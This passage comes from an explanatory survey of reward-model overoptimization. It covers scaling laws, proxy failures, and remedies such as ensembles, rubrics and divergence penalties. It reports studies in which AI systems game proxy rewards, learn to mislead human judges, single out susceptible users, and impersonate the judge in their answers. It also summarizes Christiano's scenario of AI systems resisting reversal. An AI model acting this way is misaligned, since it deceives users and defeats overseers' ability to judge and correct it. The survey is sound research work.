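Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. In September 2026, Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They prove it for a simplified setting with a large pool of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A dataset contains comparisons of M pairs from this pool. When a prompt arrives, each answer has a probability p of being relevant to it. A policy then uses the comparisons to pick a relevant answer, while staying within K nats of a base policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its average gain over that base policy is limited:

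gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The data limit the gain because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers. The data contain no information about any other answer, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the policy finds the top answer among the roughly 2pM that are both relevant and in the data. The highest of N normal draws is on average no more than σ√(2 log N) above the mean, which gives the part of the formula that contains M.

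The divergence budget limits the gain however much data there is. Choosing without any knowledge of the rewards gains nothing, and a small divergence allows only a small departure from such choices. For any positive number t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is tightest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

If every answer is relevant to every prompt (p = 1) and the divergence budget is ample, the ceiling is about 3.9 standard deviations with 1,000 comparisons and about 5.4 with 1,000,000. A thousand times as much data raises it by only 38%. If just one answer in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt, the ceiling with a million comparisons is only 3.9.

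Aouad and colleagues also show that policies can come reasonably close to this ceiling. One policy takes √(2M) answers, compares every pair and picks the highest-ranked relevant answer. With a million comparisons, it ranks 1,414 answers, the best of which averages about 3.3 standard deviations above the mean. For very large M, this policy comes within a factor of √2 of the ceiling.

In this setting, the true objective can level off as optimization increases, but it need not fall. The proxy in the proof gives each answer the average true reward that the comparisons imply, so an answer missing from the data gets an average score. Optimizing harder against such a proxy cannot lower the expected true reward. Limited data alone therefore explain a plateau, but a decline also requires a reward model that overrates answers on which it has little data, as neural networks often do. The proxy in the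 proof avoids this error because it starts with the correct distribution of rewards, which no developer has.

### How well the law fits

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak depends on M with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 pairs of answers for each prompt. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts from a separate language model. They then found the value of n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n gave the highest average gold reward for each proxy.

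With the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and a line in log M for 99.0%, so this experiment hardly distinguishes the two. Lines in √M and M fitted worse, at 80.3% and 57.1%. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking, the line in log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than the line in √log M, at 95.4% against 95.1%. With noiseless labels, √log M fitted the two larger proxies significantly better than log M, although the difference was still small.

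The two formulas are hard to tell apart because log M only rises from 6.4 to 12.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their predictions differ more for larger datasets. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 300 million would add about 85% of the gain seen across the experiment's range if the gain grows with the square root of log M, and about 111% if it grows with log M.

The experiment supports the law's general shape more than its details. The fit was good even though gold scores for individual prompts did not follow the normal distribution that the theorem assumes. But 8,192 draws amount to only 8 nats of optimization. With p = 1, the formula implies that this budget limits the gains beyond about 1,500 comparisons, yet adding comparisons kept helping up to 300,000. Either the proxies were still well below the ceiling, or only a small fraction of the data was relevant to each prompt. Aouad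 and colleagues also imitated reinforcement learning by giving more weight to answers with higher proxy scores, and got similar results, but they did not train a policy or use human preferences.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that standard training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data on the base policy's answers, because the optimized policy gives answers unlike those the reward model learned from.

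A proxy can learn much more from the same number of comparisons if the pairs are better chosen. The theorem assumes that the choice of pairs does not depend on the results of earlier comparisons. *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a paper from Google DeepMind, drops this assumption. As it learned, the system requested judgements on the pairs of answers whose outcome it was least able to predict. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched a standard method that used 200,000. The researchers extrapolate that a million comparisons chosen this way would match a billion ordinary ones. If that holds with human judges, the number of comparisons is a poor measure of how much a proxy can learn.

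### Training without a separate reward model

Some developers train the policy directly on people's comparisons of answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both probabilities against the base policy's. The trained model is its own proxy, because the change in an answer's probability serves as an implicit reward.

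Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) and two similar methods, each with seven strengths of KL penalty, and asked GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the models diverged further from the starting model, their win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, the largest model usually did best within the first quarter of the training data and got worse after that.

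Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning fit these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in d, the form of their best-of-n law, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning law. The rise and fall in win rates is therefore better established than its exact formula.

The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately. The largest was less prone to it and, under one of the three methods, showed little or none. Because the same network is both proxy and policy, the experiment cannot separate the effect of a larger proxy from that of a larger policy. Smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

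Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the huge number of possible answers that appear in none of the comparisons. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons between the first and second, with each winning once. DPO fits these data equally well with any probabilities that keep those two answers equally likely. It can give each of them a probability of 50%, or it can give the third answer, which is in neither comparison, 100%.

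Collecting new comparisons during training reduces this gap in the data, but ratings can still decline. Raychev and colleagues used a form of DPO in which the judge compared newly generated answers throughout training. Between the peak and the end of training, ratings fell by an average of 60 points with judges that answered directly and 130 points with judges that reasoned first.

### More capable agents under the same proxy

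If optimization keeps getting stronger, people need to know whether a proxy that is safe for today's system will be safe for a more capable one. Gao and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, since its answers were better to begin with. But the two policies had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores, and their gold rewards peaked at nearly the same divergence.

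Two model sizes are limited evidence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) discusses this result alongside an earlier, more worrying one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) kept flawed proxies fixed while making agents more capable. They built nine proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting Covid restrictions, giving insulin to diabetes patients and playing the Atari game Riverraid. The largest neural networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task. Larger networks got lower true reward with five of the nine proxies, and the drop was sudden with four of those five.

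In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The true objective was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Agents with small networks let their cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This kept the many cars already on the highway moving quickly, which raised the average speed but left the passengers on the ramp stuck. The change would have been hard to predict from the results for smaller networks.

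True reward also fell when Pan and colleagues increased capability in ways other than network size, by training an Atari agent for longer, letting the traffic agent control acceleration more precisely, or giving the Covid agent more accurate infection data. Other proxies remained harmless. For example, when the researchers rewarded a Riverraid agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew better and earned more points in the actual game.

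Checking whether the proxy correlated with the true reward would have missed most of these failures. The two remained positively correlated in every task except merging, even in the behaviour of agents that were exploiting the proxy. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by measuring how differently they acted from a trusted one. Each detector failed on at least one task, where it gave a harmful policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time (guessing would achieve 50%). People who plan to stop optimizing when results get worse may therefore need a way to measure the true objective itself.

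In a recent study of language models by Raychev and colleagues, larger policies produced better stories when the judges answered directly. But when the judges reasoned first, the policy with 8 billion parameters reached the highest peak and then began to decline after about 130 training steps. The 4-billion policy peaked at around step 320, and the two smaller ones peaked at about step 460, near the end of the recorded training. This contradicts the idea that policy size has little effect on the turning point, at least for some proxies.

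*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images and found that reward hacking became less common as models grew, but did not disappear. A model with 32 billion parameters still did worse in 54.9% of cases with a reward based only on the outcome, and in 26.4% with a better-designed reward. Greater capability and a better proxy helped together here, the opposite of the pattern in the traffic simulation. Larger networks can find more exploits, but they can also be better at the intended task, and the proxy determines which of these earns more reward.

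Gao and colleagues warned that their laws might fail once models can exploit a proxy deliberately. These results do not test that warning, but *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes behavior closer to deliberate exploitation. Language models trained on a flawed reward learned an internal representation of the difference between the proxy and the gold reward. When the researchers blocked one exploit, the models switched to another. Training on the gold reward suppressed the hacking, but it returned quickly once the models trained on the proxy again. For models like these, a turning point measured before they learned to recognize the proxy's flaws could greatly overstate how much optimization the proxy can bear.

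### What a synthetic gold reward cannot show

Experiments with a gold reward measure how far the proxy diverges from it, so they cannot detect any difference between the gold reward and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. If a gold reward model made the same mistake as the human judges, the experiment would record this trick as a success.

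Gold models make odd judgements. In the riddle about holes and water, best-of-30,000 selected an answer that described a pothole as a structural weakness in a road. The gold model scored it at 0.55, higher than "A sponge". Raychev and colleagues found that, in one setting, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy began with the same line. When they used a different model to compare stories from policies trained with direct judges and with reasoning judges, it rated the supposedly better stories higher in only 42 of 80 cases. Their gold judge's ratings matched Reddit votes on 79% of human-written pairs, but nobody knows how well they match readers' preferences for stories from an optimized policy.

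The proxy and the gold model may also share mistakes. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models for both, and Raychev and colleagues used Qwen3 models. If the two models overrate the same answers, the gold reward will keep rising after human judges would have seen a decline, and the measured turning point will be too late. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by using a different model family for each.

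The experimenters also had information that developers lack. Aouad and colleagues used the gold reward to find the best n for each proxy. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, the same simulated judge supplied the training comparisons and graded the final policy. Without a gold reward, a developer must estimate the peak from people's judgements of optimized answers. Those judgements may contain the same errors that the proxy learned from people.

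## Experiments that compare better proxies with restrained optimization

A remedy for overoptimization can look better than it is if researchers compare it with a system optimized for too long. Suppose the gold reward rises to 1.0 during training and then falls to 0.4 by the end. A remedy that finishes at 0.9 more than doubles the final result, but stopping the original training at its peak would have done better. Comparing peaks is more useful because it shows whether the remedy improves the best result developers can get. A remedy that leaves the peak unchanged can still help by reducing the loss from training past it, since developers rarely know where the peak is.

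### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same answer. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

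For example, suppose four models give an answer 2 points and a fifth gives it 7, while all five give another answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 3 points to 2.5, but only because of the fifth model's score. The second answer ranks higher if we use the lowest score (2.5 to 2) or subtract half the variance from the mean (2.5 to 1). Taking the mean improves the proxy by cancelling some of its noise, but adds no restraint. The other two methods also add restraint, but only for answers on which the models disagree.

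Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a policy of 1.4 billion parameters and a gold model of 7 billion. Because human labellers often disagree, they also ran a version in which 25% of the preference labels were wrong. Under best-of-12,500, or about 8.4 nats, ensembles of reward models improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. These figures compare results at the end of the range, so they include any gold reward that single reward models lost after peaking. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing variance among its scores prevented any decline in this range, but averaging the scores still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

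In reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which greatly reduced performance. In this experiment, optimizing the better proxy required less restraint. Ensembles also helped when the reward models were larger or had more training data, so developers can combine these improvements.

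An ensemble cannot detect an error that all its members share. If all five models give a bad answer 7 points, the lowest score is 7 and the variance is zero. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds beat single reward models, but some reward hacking remained because all the members made similar mistakes.

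Shared errors also limit the benefit of adding more models. Suppose each model's noise is normally distributed with the same variance as the true value, and half of that variance comes from errors that all the models share. Selection using one model achieves 71% of the possible gain. Averaging five models raises this to 79%, and averaging infinitely many would raise it only to 82%.

### Proxies that recognize the best answers

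Errors about the best answers matter most under strong optimization. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, give a formula for their effect. They assume that both true scores and proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 among the base policy's answers, and that training finds the best policy for a given KL penalty β. If g(u) is the true score of the answers that the proxy scores at u, the policy's average true score is:

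∫ g(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. As the penalty weakens, β shrinks and the exponential puts nearly all the weight on answers with proxy scores close to 1.

A proxy that is perfect except that it ranks the best 10% of answers in reverse order picks the better of two random answers 99% of the time. Another proxy ranks the best 10% correctly and the other 90% in reverse, so it picks the better answer only 19% of the time. At 1.3 nats, the formula gives average true scores of 0.89 for the first proxy and 0.64 for the second. At 3.6 nats, the first has fallen from its peak to 0.91, while the second has reached 0.99.

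Zhang and colleagues used rubrics to try to build proxies that rank the best answers correctly. A rubric is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for one prompt. A language model checks an answer against each criterion, and the score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. The base policy rarely gives excellent answers, so the researchers collected some from stronger models. GPT-4.1 compared the two answers that scored highest under the current rubric, added criteria to distinguish them, and repeated the process. In one medical example, two strong answers tied until the rubric included a criterion for stating that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis.

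They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on these rubrics and compared its answers with those of a stronger version of the same model. On health questions, its win rate was 21.7% with the initial rubrics and 34.4% with rubrics refined on four varied pairs of very good answers. On finance questions, the rates were 37.2% and 49.6%. Refining the rubrics on one pair of merely good answers helped much less, giving 22.4% on health and 39.1% on finance.

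In longer training runs, win rates for models trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then fell quickly. Models trained on the refined rubrics, the better proxy, reached higher win rates and kept them for much longer before they too began to decline. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers, which may exaggerate the gains. But scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics from experts, also rose from 0.300 to 0.351.

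Even the refined rubrics agreed with the judge on only 48% of pairs of strong answers, up from 40%, with ties counted as errors. *CARE* (2026) proposes updating rubrics during training. When an answer gets a high score but is much worse than a reference answer with a similar score, developers can rewrite the flawed criterion or add a missing one. This can backfire, as can retraining a reward model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that policies and evaluators that change together often come to share blind spots.

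*APLOT* (2025) improves reward models that learn from comparisons by adjusting how far apart they should score the two answers in each training pair. In its best-of-n test, which used a gold model with 27 billion parameters, the gold reward rose steadily across the whole range tested. Any turning point therefore lies beyond that range, but the test doesn't show how far.

### A penalty that raises the peak

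The KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiments worked much like early stopping, but other forms of restraint can raise the peak true reward by steering optimization away from situations where the proxy fails.

Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward in situations and actions typical of the base policy. They define reward hacking as the breakdown of this correlation, when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. This definition excludes objectives that were never related to the goal, and it matches the sense of "breaks" in which people end up worse off than they started. In Pan and colleagues' traffic task, for example, average speed predicts commute times well until cars stop indefinitely on the ramp, which human drivers rarely do.

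Their method compares the two policies' overall mix of situations and actions instead of their individual actions. It also replaces KL divergence with chi-squared divergence. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio of the new frequency to the old one, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself and subtracts one. If a behaviour takes up 1% of the new policy's time and is 1,000 times as common as before, it adds about 0.07 to the KL divergence but about 10 to the chi-squared divergence.

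Nobody can calculate these frequencies directly in a complex environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's, and use its output to estimate the ratio. The new policy loses reward for behaviour that the network identifies as much more typical of it than of the base policy.

They tested the method on traffic control, Covid restrictions, insulin for diabetes patients and a simple grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. In the grid world, the robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. They also trained a chat model, for which the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent. The table shows the true reward in each case, with traffic and insulin in thousands:

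| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Covid | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

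The researchers reported each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward, so the table compares the penalties' best results. The chi-squared penalty did better in all five tasks, but in chat the difference was only 0.13, while results with the KL penalty had a standard deviation of 0.27 between runs. A developer without access to the true reward would have to choose the penalty's strength some other way.

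Restraint only partly made up for what the proxy left out. In the traffic and insulin tasks, training with the chi-squared penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the Covid task, where the proxy omits the political cost of restrictions, it achieved only 11%. The best penalty for that task, a KL penalty on how often the policy reached each situation, achieved 21%. Much of the remaining improvement probably required a better proxy.

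### Better proxies and restraint on the same tasks

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, compare the two remedies directly by choosing among a model's answers with different reward models and different amounts of caution. They first prove a limit on what caution can achieve. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the proxy on the base policy's answers. Let C be the average factor by which an ideal policy makes its answers more likely than the base policy does. If the base policy solves a problem 1% of the time, a policy that always solves it has a C of 100. In the worst case, every selection method falls short of the ideal policy by at least:

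¼ × √C × ε

With C = 100 and ε = 0.1, the shortfall is at least 0.25, where a correct answer is worth 1. Halving the proxy's error halves this minimum, and so does using a base policy that gives correct answers four times as often, but more caution cannot reduce it.

Best-of-n often does worse than this minimum. It can make an answer up to n times as likely, so the answers it selects can have a mean squared error as high as nε², which is a typical error of √n × ε. A small n limits this error but may miss the good answers. Even with the best choice of n, the worst-case loss shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3). Ignoring constants, a proxy error of 0.001 leads to a loss of 0.01.

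Huang and colleagues propose *pessimistic selection*, which reaches the minimum up to a constant factor. The algorithm draws n answers and calculates a cutoff score. It then goes through the answers, rejecting any below the cutoff and accepting each of the others with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. It returns the first answer it accepts. This approximates the policy that maximizes the proxy under a chi-squared penalty, without any training.

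The parameter β controls how cautious the method is. If proxy scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.02, the cutoff is 0.8, and the highest-scoring answers become 10 times as likely as under the base policy. Drawing more answers does not raise this factor, whereas each extra draw makes best-of-n select more aggressively. To choose the β that reaches the theoretical minimum, developers would need to know C and ε, and they usually do not.

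Huang and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics and chemistry questions with four reward models and several base policies. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on grade-school mathematics for Mistral-7B, an open language model:

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma (2 billion) | +22.5% | +25.4% |
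| Llama (3 billion) | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ArmoRM (8 billion) | +63.7% | +53.2% |

With the weakest reward model, adding caution turned a loss into a small gain. Switching to the strongest reward model, without adding caution, turned the same loss into a 64% gain. Adding caution then reduced that gain by about 10 percentage points. Larger reward models were not always better proxies, since the 3-billion-parameter model beat the 8-billion-parameter one on harder mathematics problems.

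The comparison was set up in favour of pessimistic selection, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for each case but always used 8,192 draws for best-of-n. They found that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performed about as well. In these tests, pessimistic selection mostly prevented the harm from drawing too many answers and did little to improve on the best performance of best-of-n. The researchers expect it to have a larger advantage on tasks where quality is a matter of degree. When answers are either right or wrong, their theory predicts that best-of-n with a suitable n is close to the best possible method.

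### Choosing how cautious to be

Under the assumptions of *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, true reward changes direction at most once as optimization gets stronger, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A proxy that ranks only the best 10% of answers correctly and reverses the rest produces the last pattern. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, the average true score first falls from 0.50 to about 0.45, then rises to nearly 1. People who stopped optimizing as soon as results got worse would miss the improvement.

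The paper's HedgeTune algorithm searches for the best setting of a selection method, such as the number of answers to draw. One method it can tune is Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. When rewards are uniformly distributed, Best-of-Poisson comes very close to the highest proxy score possible at a given KL divergence. In the experiments, hedging significantly outperformed ordinary best-of-n with little extra computation. But for a given proxy and selection method, HedgeTune can only find the existing peak in true reward.

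A single setting may be too cautious for some prompts and too aggressive for others. *Best-of-Tails* adjusts the setting for each prompt according to how the proxy scores cluster near their maximum. It scales the scores to run from 0 to 1 and takes roughly the top √n of them. It then calculates κ, which is the average of

log [(1 − next score below this group) / (1 − score in this group)]

A large κ means that many answers score close to the maximum, where the method treats the proxy as less trustworthy. The algorithm converts κ into a caution level:

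α = 1 + κ / (κ + κ₀)

Here κ₀ is the median κ across prompts, so a typical prompt has an α of 1.5. Finally, the algorithm picks an answer at random, weighting an answer with score r by [1 + (α − 1)r/λ]^(1/(α − 1)), where λ is a fixed setting. With λ = 0.1, an answer that scores 1 is about 148 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.5 when α is close to 1, 2.9 times as likely when α is 1.5, and 1.8 times as likely when α is 2.

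*Best-of-Tails* tested the adaptive method with up to 1,024 answers per prompt on mathematics, chemistry and general instructions. As the number of answers grew, the true reward from best-of-n often began to fall, while pessimistic selection stopped improving early. The adaptive method reached a higher true reward than pessimistic selection and avoided the decline seen with best-of-n. Its advantage depended on the models. It beat all the other methods on hard mathematics with Mistral-7B and the Gemma reward model, but it only matched best-of-n on one multiple-choice test and only matched pessimistic selection on one grade-school mathematics test.

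The method doesn't measure the proxy's errors, so it restrains optimization when many answers score near the maximum, even if those answers really are excellent. Its estimate of κ can also be unreliable with fewer than about 50 answers.

The table below separates effects on the peak from effects on the turning point. Coste and colleagues' gains and the gain from a stronger reward model are differences between results at the end of the tested range, so they may overstate how much the peak rose.

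| Study | What changed | Peak true reward | Turning point | Range tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coste and colleagues | Five reward models instead of one | Final reward up to 30% higher with clean labels, 75% with noisy ones | None under best-of-n with the two cautious methods | Best-of-12,500 (8.4 nats) and 3,000 reinforcement learning steps |
| Zhang and colleagues | Rubrics refined on very good answers | Higher | Later | Extended reinforcement learning |
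| Laidlaw and colleagues | Chi-squared penalty instead of KL | Clearly higher in four of five tasks | Not measured | Full training at many penalty strengths |
| Huang and colleagues | Stronger reward model | Final accuracy much higher | Later or absent in some cases | Best-of-8,192 (8 nats) |
| Huang and colleagues | Pessimistic selection | Similar to best-of-n with a well-chosen n | Little or no decline | Up to 8,192 answers |
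| *Best-of-Tails* | Caution adjusted for each prompt | Higher than pessimistic selection, and sometimes higher than best-of-n | Little or no decline | Up to 1,024 answers |

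## Human judgement as the proxy

Without a gold reward, people have only their own verdicts, which are a proxy for what they want. A reward model that copied its labellers perfectly would also copy their mistakes, and a policy optimized against it would learn to exploit them. Once the reward model copies its labellers well, improving the proxy further requires improving their judgement.

### Three targets

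Someone asks an AI adviser whether to take a job in another city. Developers could train the adviser to maximize her *immediate approval*, the rating she gives right after reading the answer. They could instead aim for her *considered judgement*, the rating she would give after a week of checking the facts and talking to someone with no stake in her decision. Or they could aim for her *reflective endorsement*, which is what she would conclude after ideal reflection, with all the relevant information and as much time as she needed. Immediate approval is easy to collect, considered judgement takes much more time and effort, and nobody can observe reflective endorsement.

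Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop training on human feedback, has explored reflective endorsement as a target. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an online essay, he defines the value of a possible world as how good he would judge it to be after idealized reflection. He defines it this way because his preferences probably have no simple description, and he would not know that description if it existed. The definition avoids the main weakness of the proxies in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof, which is that they omit some of the features people value. A person who reflects for long enough can remember a feature, such as beauty, that a list left out.

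In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to specify a goal of this kind precisely. To his knowledge, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

### What goes wrong when easily measured goals win

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano explains why measured outcomes worry him. Trial and error is a powerful way to reach any goal that people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would help create the society he wants can't do this, because no quick measurement shows whether the help worked. Machine learning can search through a huge number of strategies, so it widens the gap between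 how well people can persuade Bob and how well they can help him.

He expects proxies throughout society to stop tracking their targets in this way. Law enforcement, for example, would at first reduce complaints and make people feel safer, but would eventually do so by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures.

Christiano accepts that better proxies help for a while, as people notice problems, improve the measures and add restrictions against manipulation. But as the system becomes more complex, improving the measures becomes too hard for human reasoning alone. People then leave that job to trial and error as well, which selects for some easily measured goal of its own. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really do get richer for a while.

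This argument differs from the proofs about fixed proxies. Here people keep revising the proxy, and it fails because they can no longer tell a better version from a worse one.

People may also lose the power to undo their mistakes. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. By then they would have no other way of getting the work done, and the system could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

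### Whether an optimizer can corrupt reflection

Since a system can only estimate reflective endorsement, Worley's argument in *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* applies here too. If people choose AI systems by observing them and judging which ones do what people want, strong enough selection will favour systems that only appear to do what people want. Worley thinks debate and similar methods might avoid this problem if carefully designed.

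An optimizer can also change what people endorse on reflection. A person's conclusions depend on which facts and arguments she encounters, and in what order. A system that controlled these might lead her to sincerely endorse something she would otherwise have rejected. If her reflective endorsement defines what is good for her, there is no independent standard for telling whether the system taught her something or brainwashed her.

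One proposed defence is to judge each plan by what people think now, before the system can change them. Steven Byrnes discusses this idea in *Act-based approval-directed agents for IDA skeptics* (2026) and traces it to Christiano's early work. (IDA is a training scheme that Christiano proposed and Byrnes rejects.) An agent that maximizes its supervisor's future approval has a reason to brainwash him, because he will approve afterwards. An agent that asks what he thinks of that plan today will drop it, because he doesn't want to be brainwashed. Byrnes compares this to a man who admires someone honest. The man might be able to trick his hero into thinking he is honest, but while planning the trick he imagines his hero being appalled by it.

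Byrnes describes two unsolved problems with this defence. An agent may consider millions of plans a year, far more than people could check, so it has to consult a learned model of the supervisor, and that model is another proxy that can diverge from the real person. The supervisor's knowledge also limits what the agent can do, because someone who has never heard of an idea in advanced nanotechnology can't say whether it is worth exploring. In addition, the defence covers only manipulation that would happen once the agent carried out its plan, so a misleading description of the plan could still fool the supervisor before then.

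Defenders of reflection reply that, unlike a fixed metric, it can correct its own errors. If pupils are only rehearsing old papers, their test scores won't show it, but parents who look at the pupils' work can find out and demand a different test. One commenter on Worley's essay suggests that a system should optimize only when it can improve some human goals without worsening any others. To do harm, it would then have to mislead people about several goals at once.

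Worley answers that correction takes time, and he expects AI to become superhuman too quickly for people to notice a deviation and intervene. But even with plenty of time, people can only correct the errors they notice, so it matters how often they realize that a system is misleading them.

### Why manipulation is not like noise

Independent noise favours good and bad answers equally, so in Kwa and colleagues' model it can't leave people worse off than the base policy would. But manipulation mainly helps wrong answers, because a correct answer can often win approval on its merits. Noise is also present before training begins, whereas training can produce manipulation, so the error may grow as optimization continues.

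Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and judges approve 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The judges approve 66% of all answers, and 82% of the approved answers are correct. Now suppose training only makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that judges approve 60% of them. The approval rate rises to 78%, but the share of approved answers that are correct falls to 69%. Developers who watched only the approval rate would think the model was improving.

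Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) observed this pattern in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained language models with a standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems. Because of the time limit, the study mainly tested quick judgement, and people with more time might have caught more errors.

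Manipulation can also target particular people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this raised the ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognize them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. At that rate, a random sample of 30 conversations would miss every susceptible user more than half the time. Further safety training, or using another language model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

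In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) followed the process through training, with an AI model in place of the human judge. They rewarded a language model for mathematical solutions that a weaker model accepted as correct. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or another participant. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The language model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

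### Helping people judge

AI systems might help judges find errors they would miss on their own. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker AI system decides between them. Researchers usually compare this with *consultancy*, in which one system argues for an answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. With human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

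Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on ten little-known scientific and technological topics. They arranged the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about their topic. Some participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, others questioned a single adviser, and others discussed a debate in groups. The researchers also ran debates with AI judges. The table shows the accuracy of individual judges before and after:

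| Judge and type of help | Before | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

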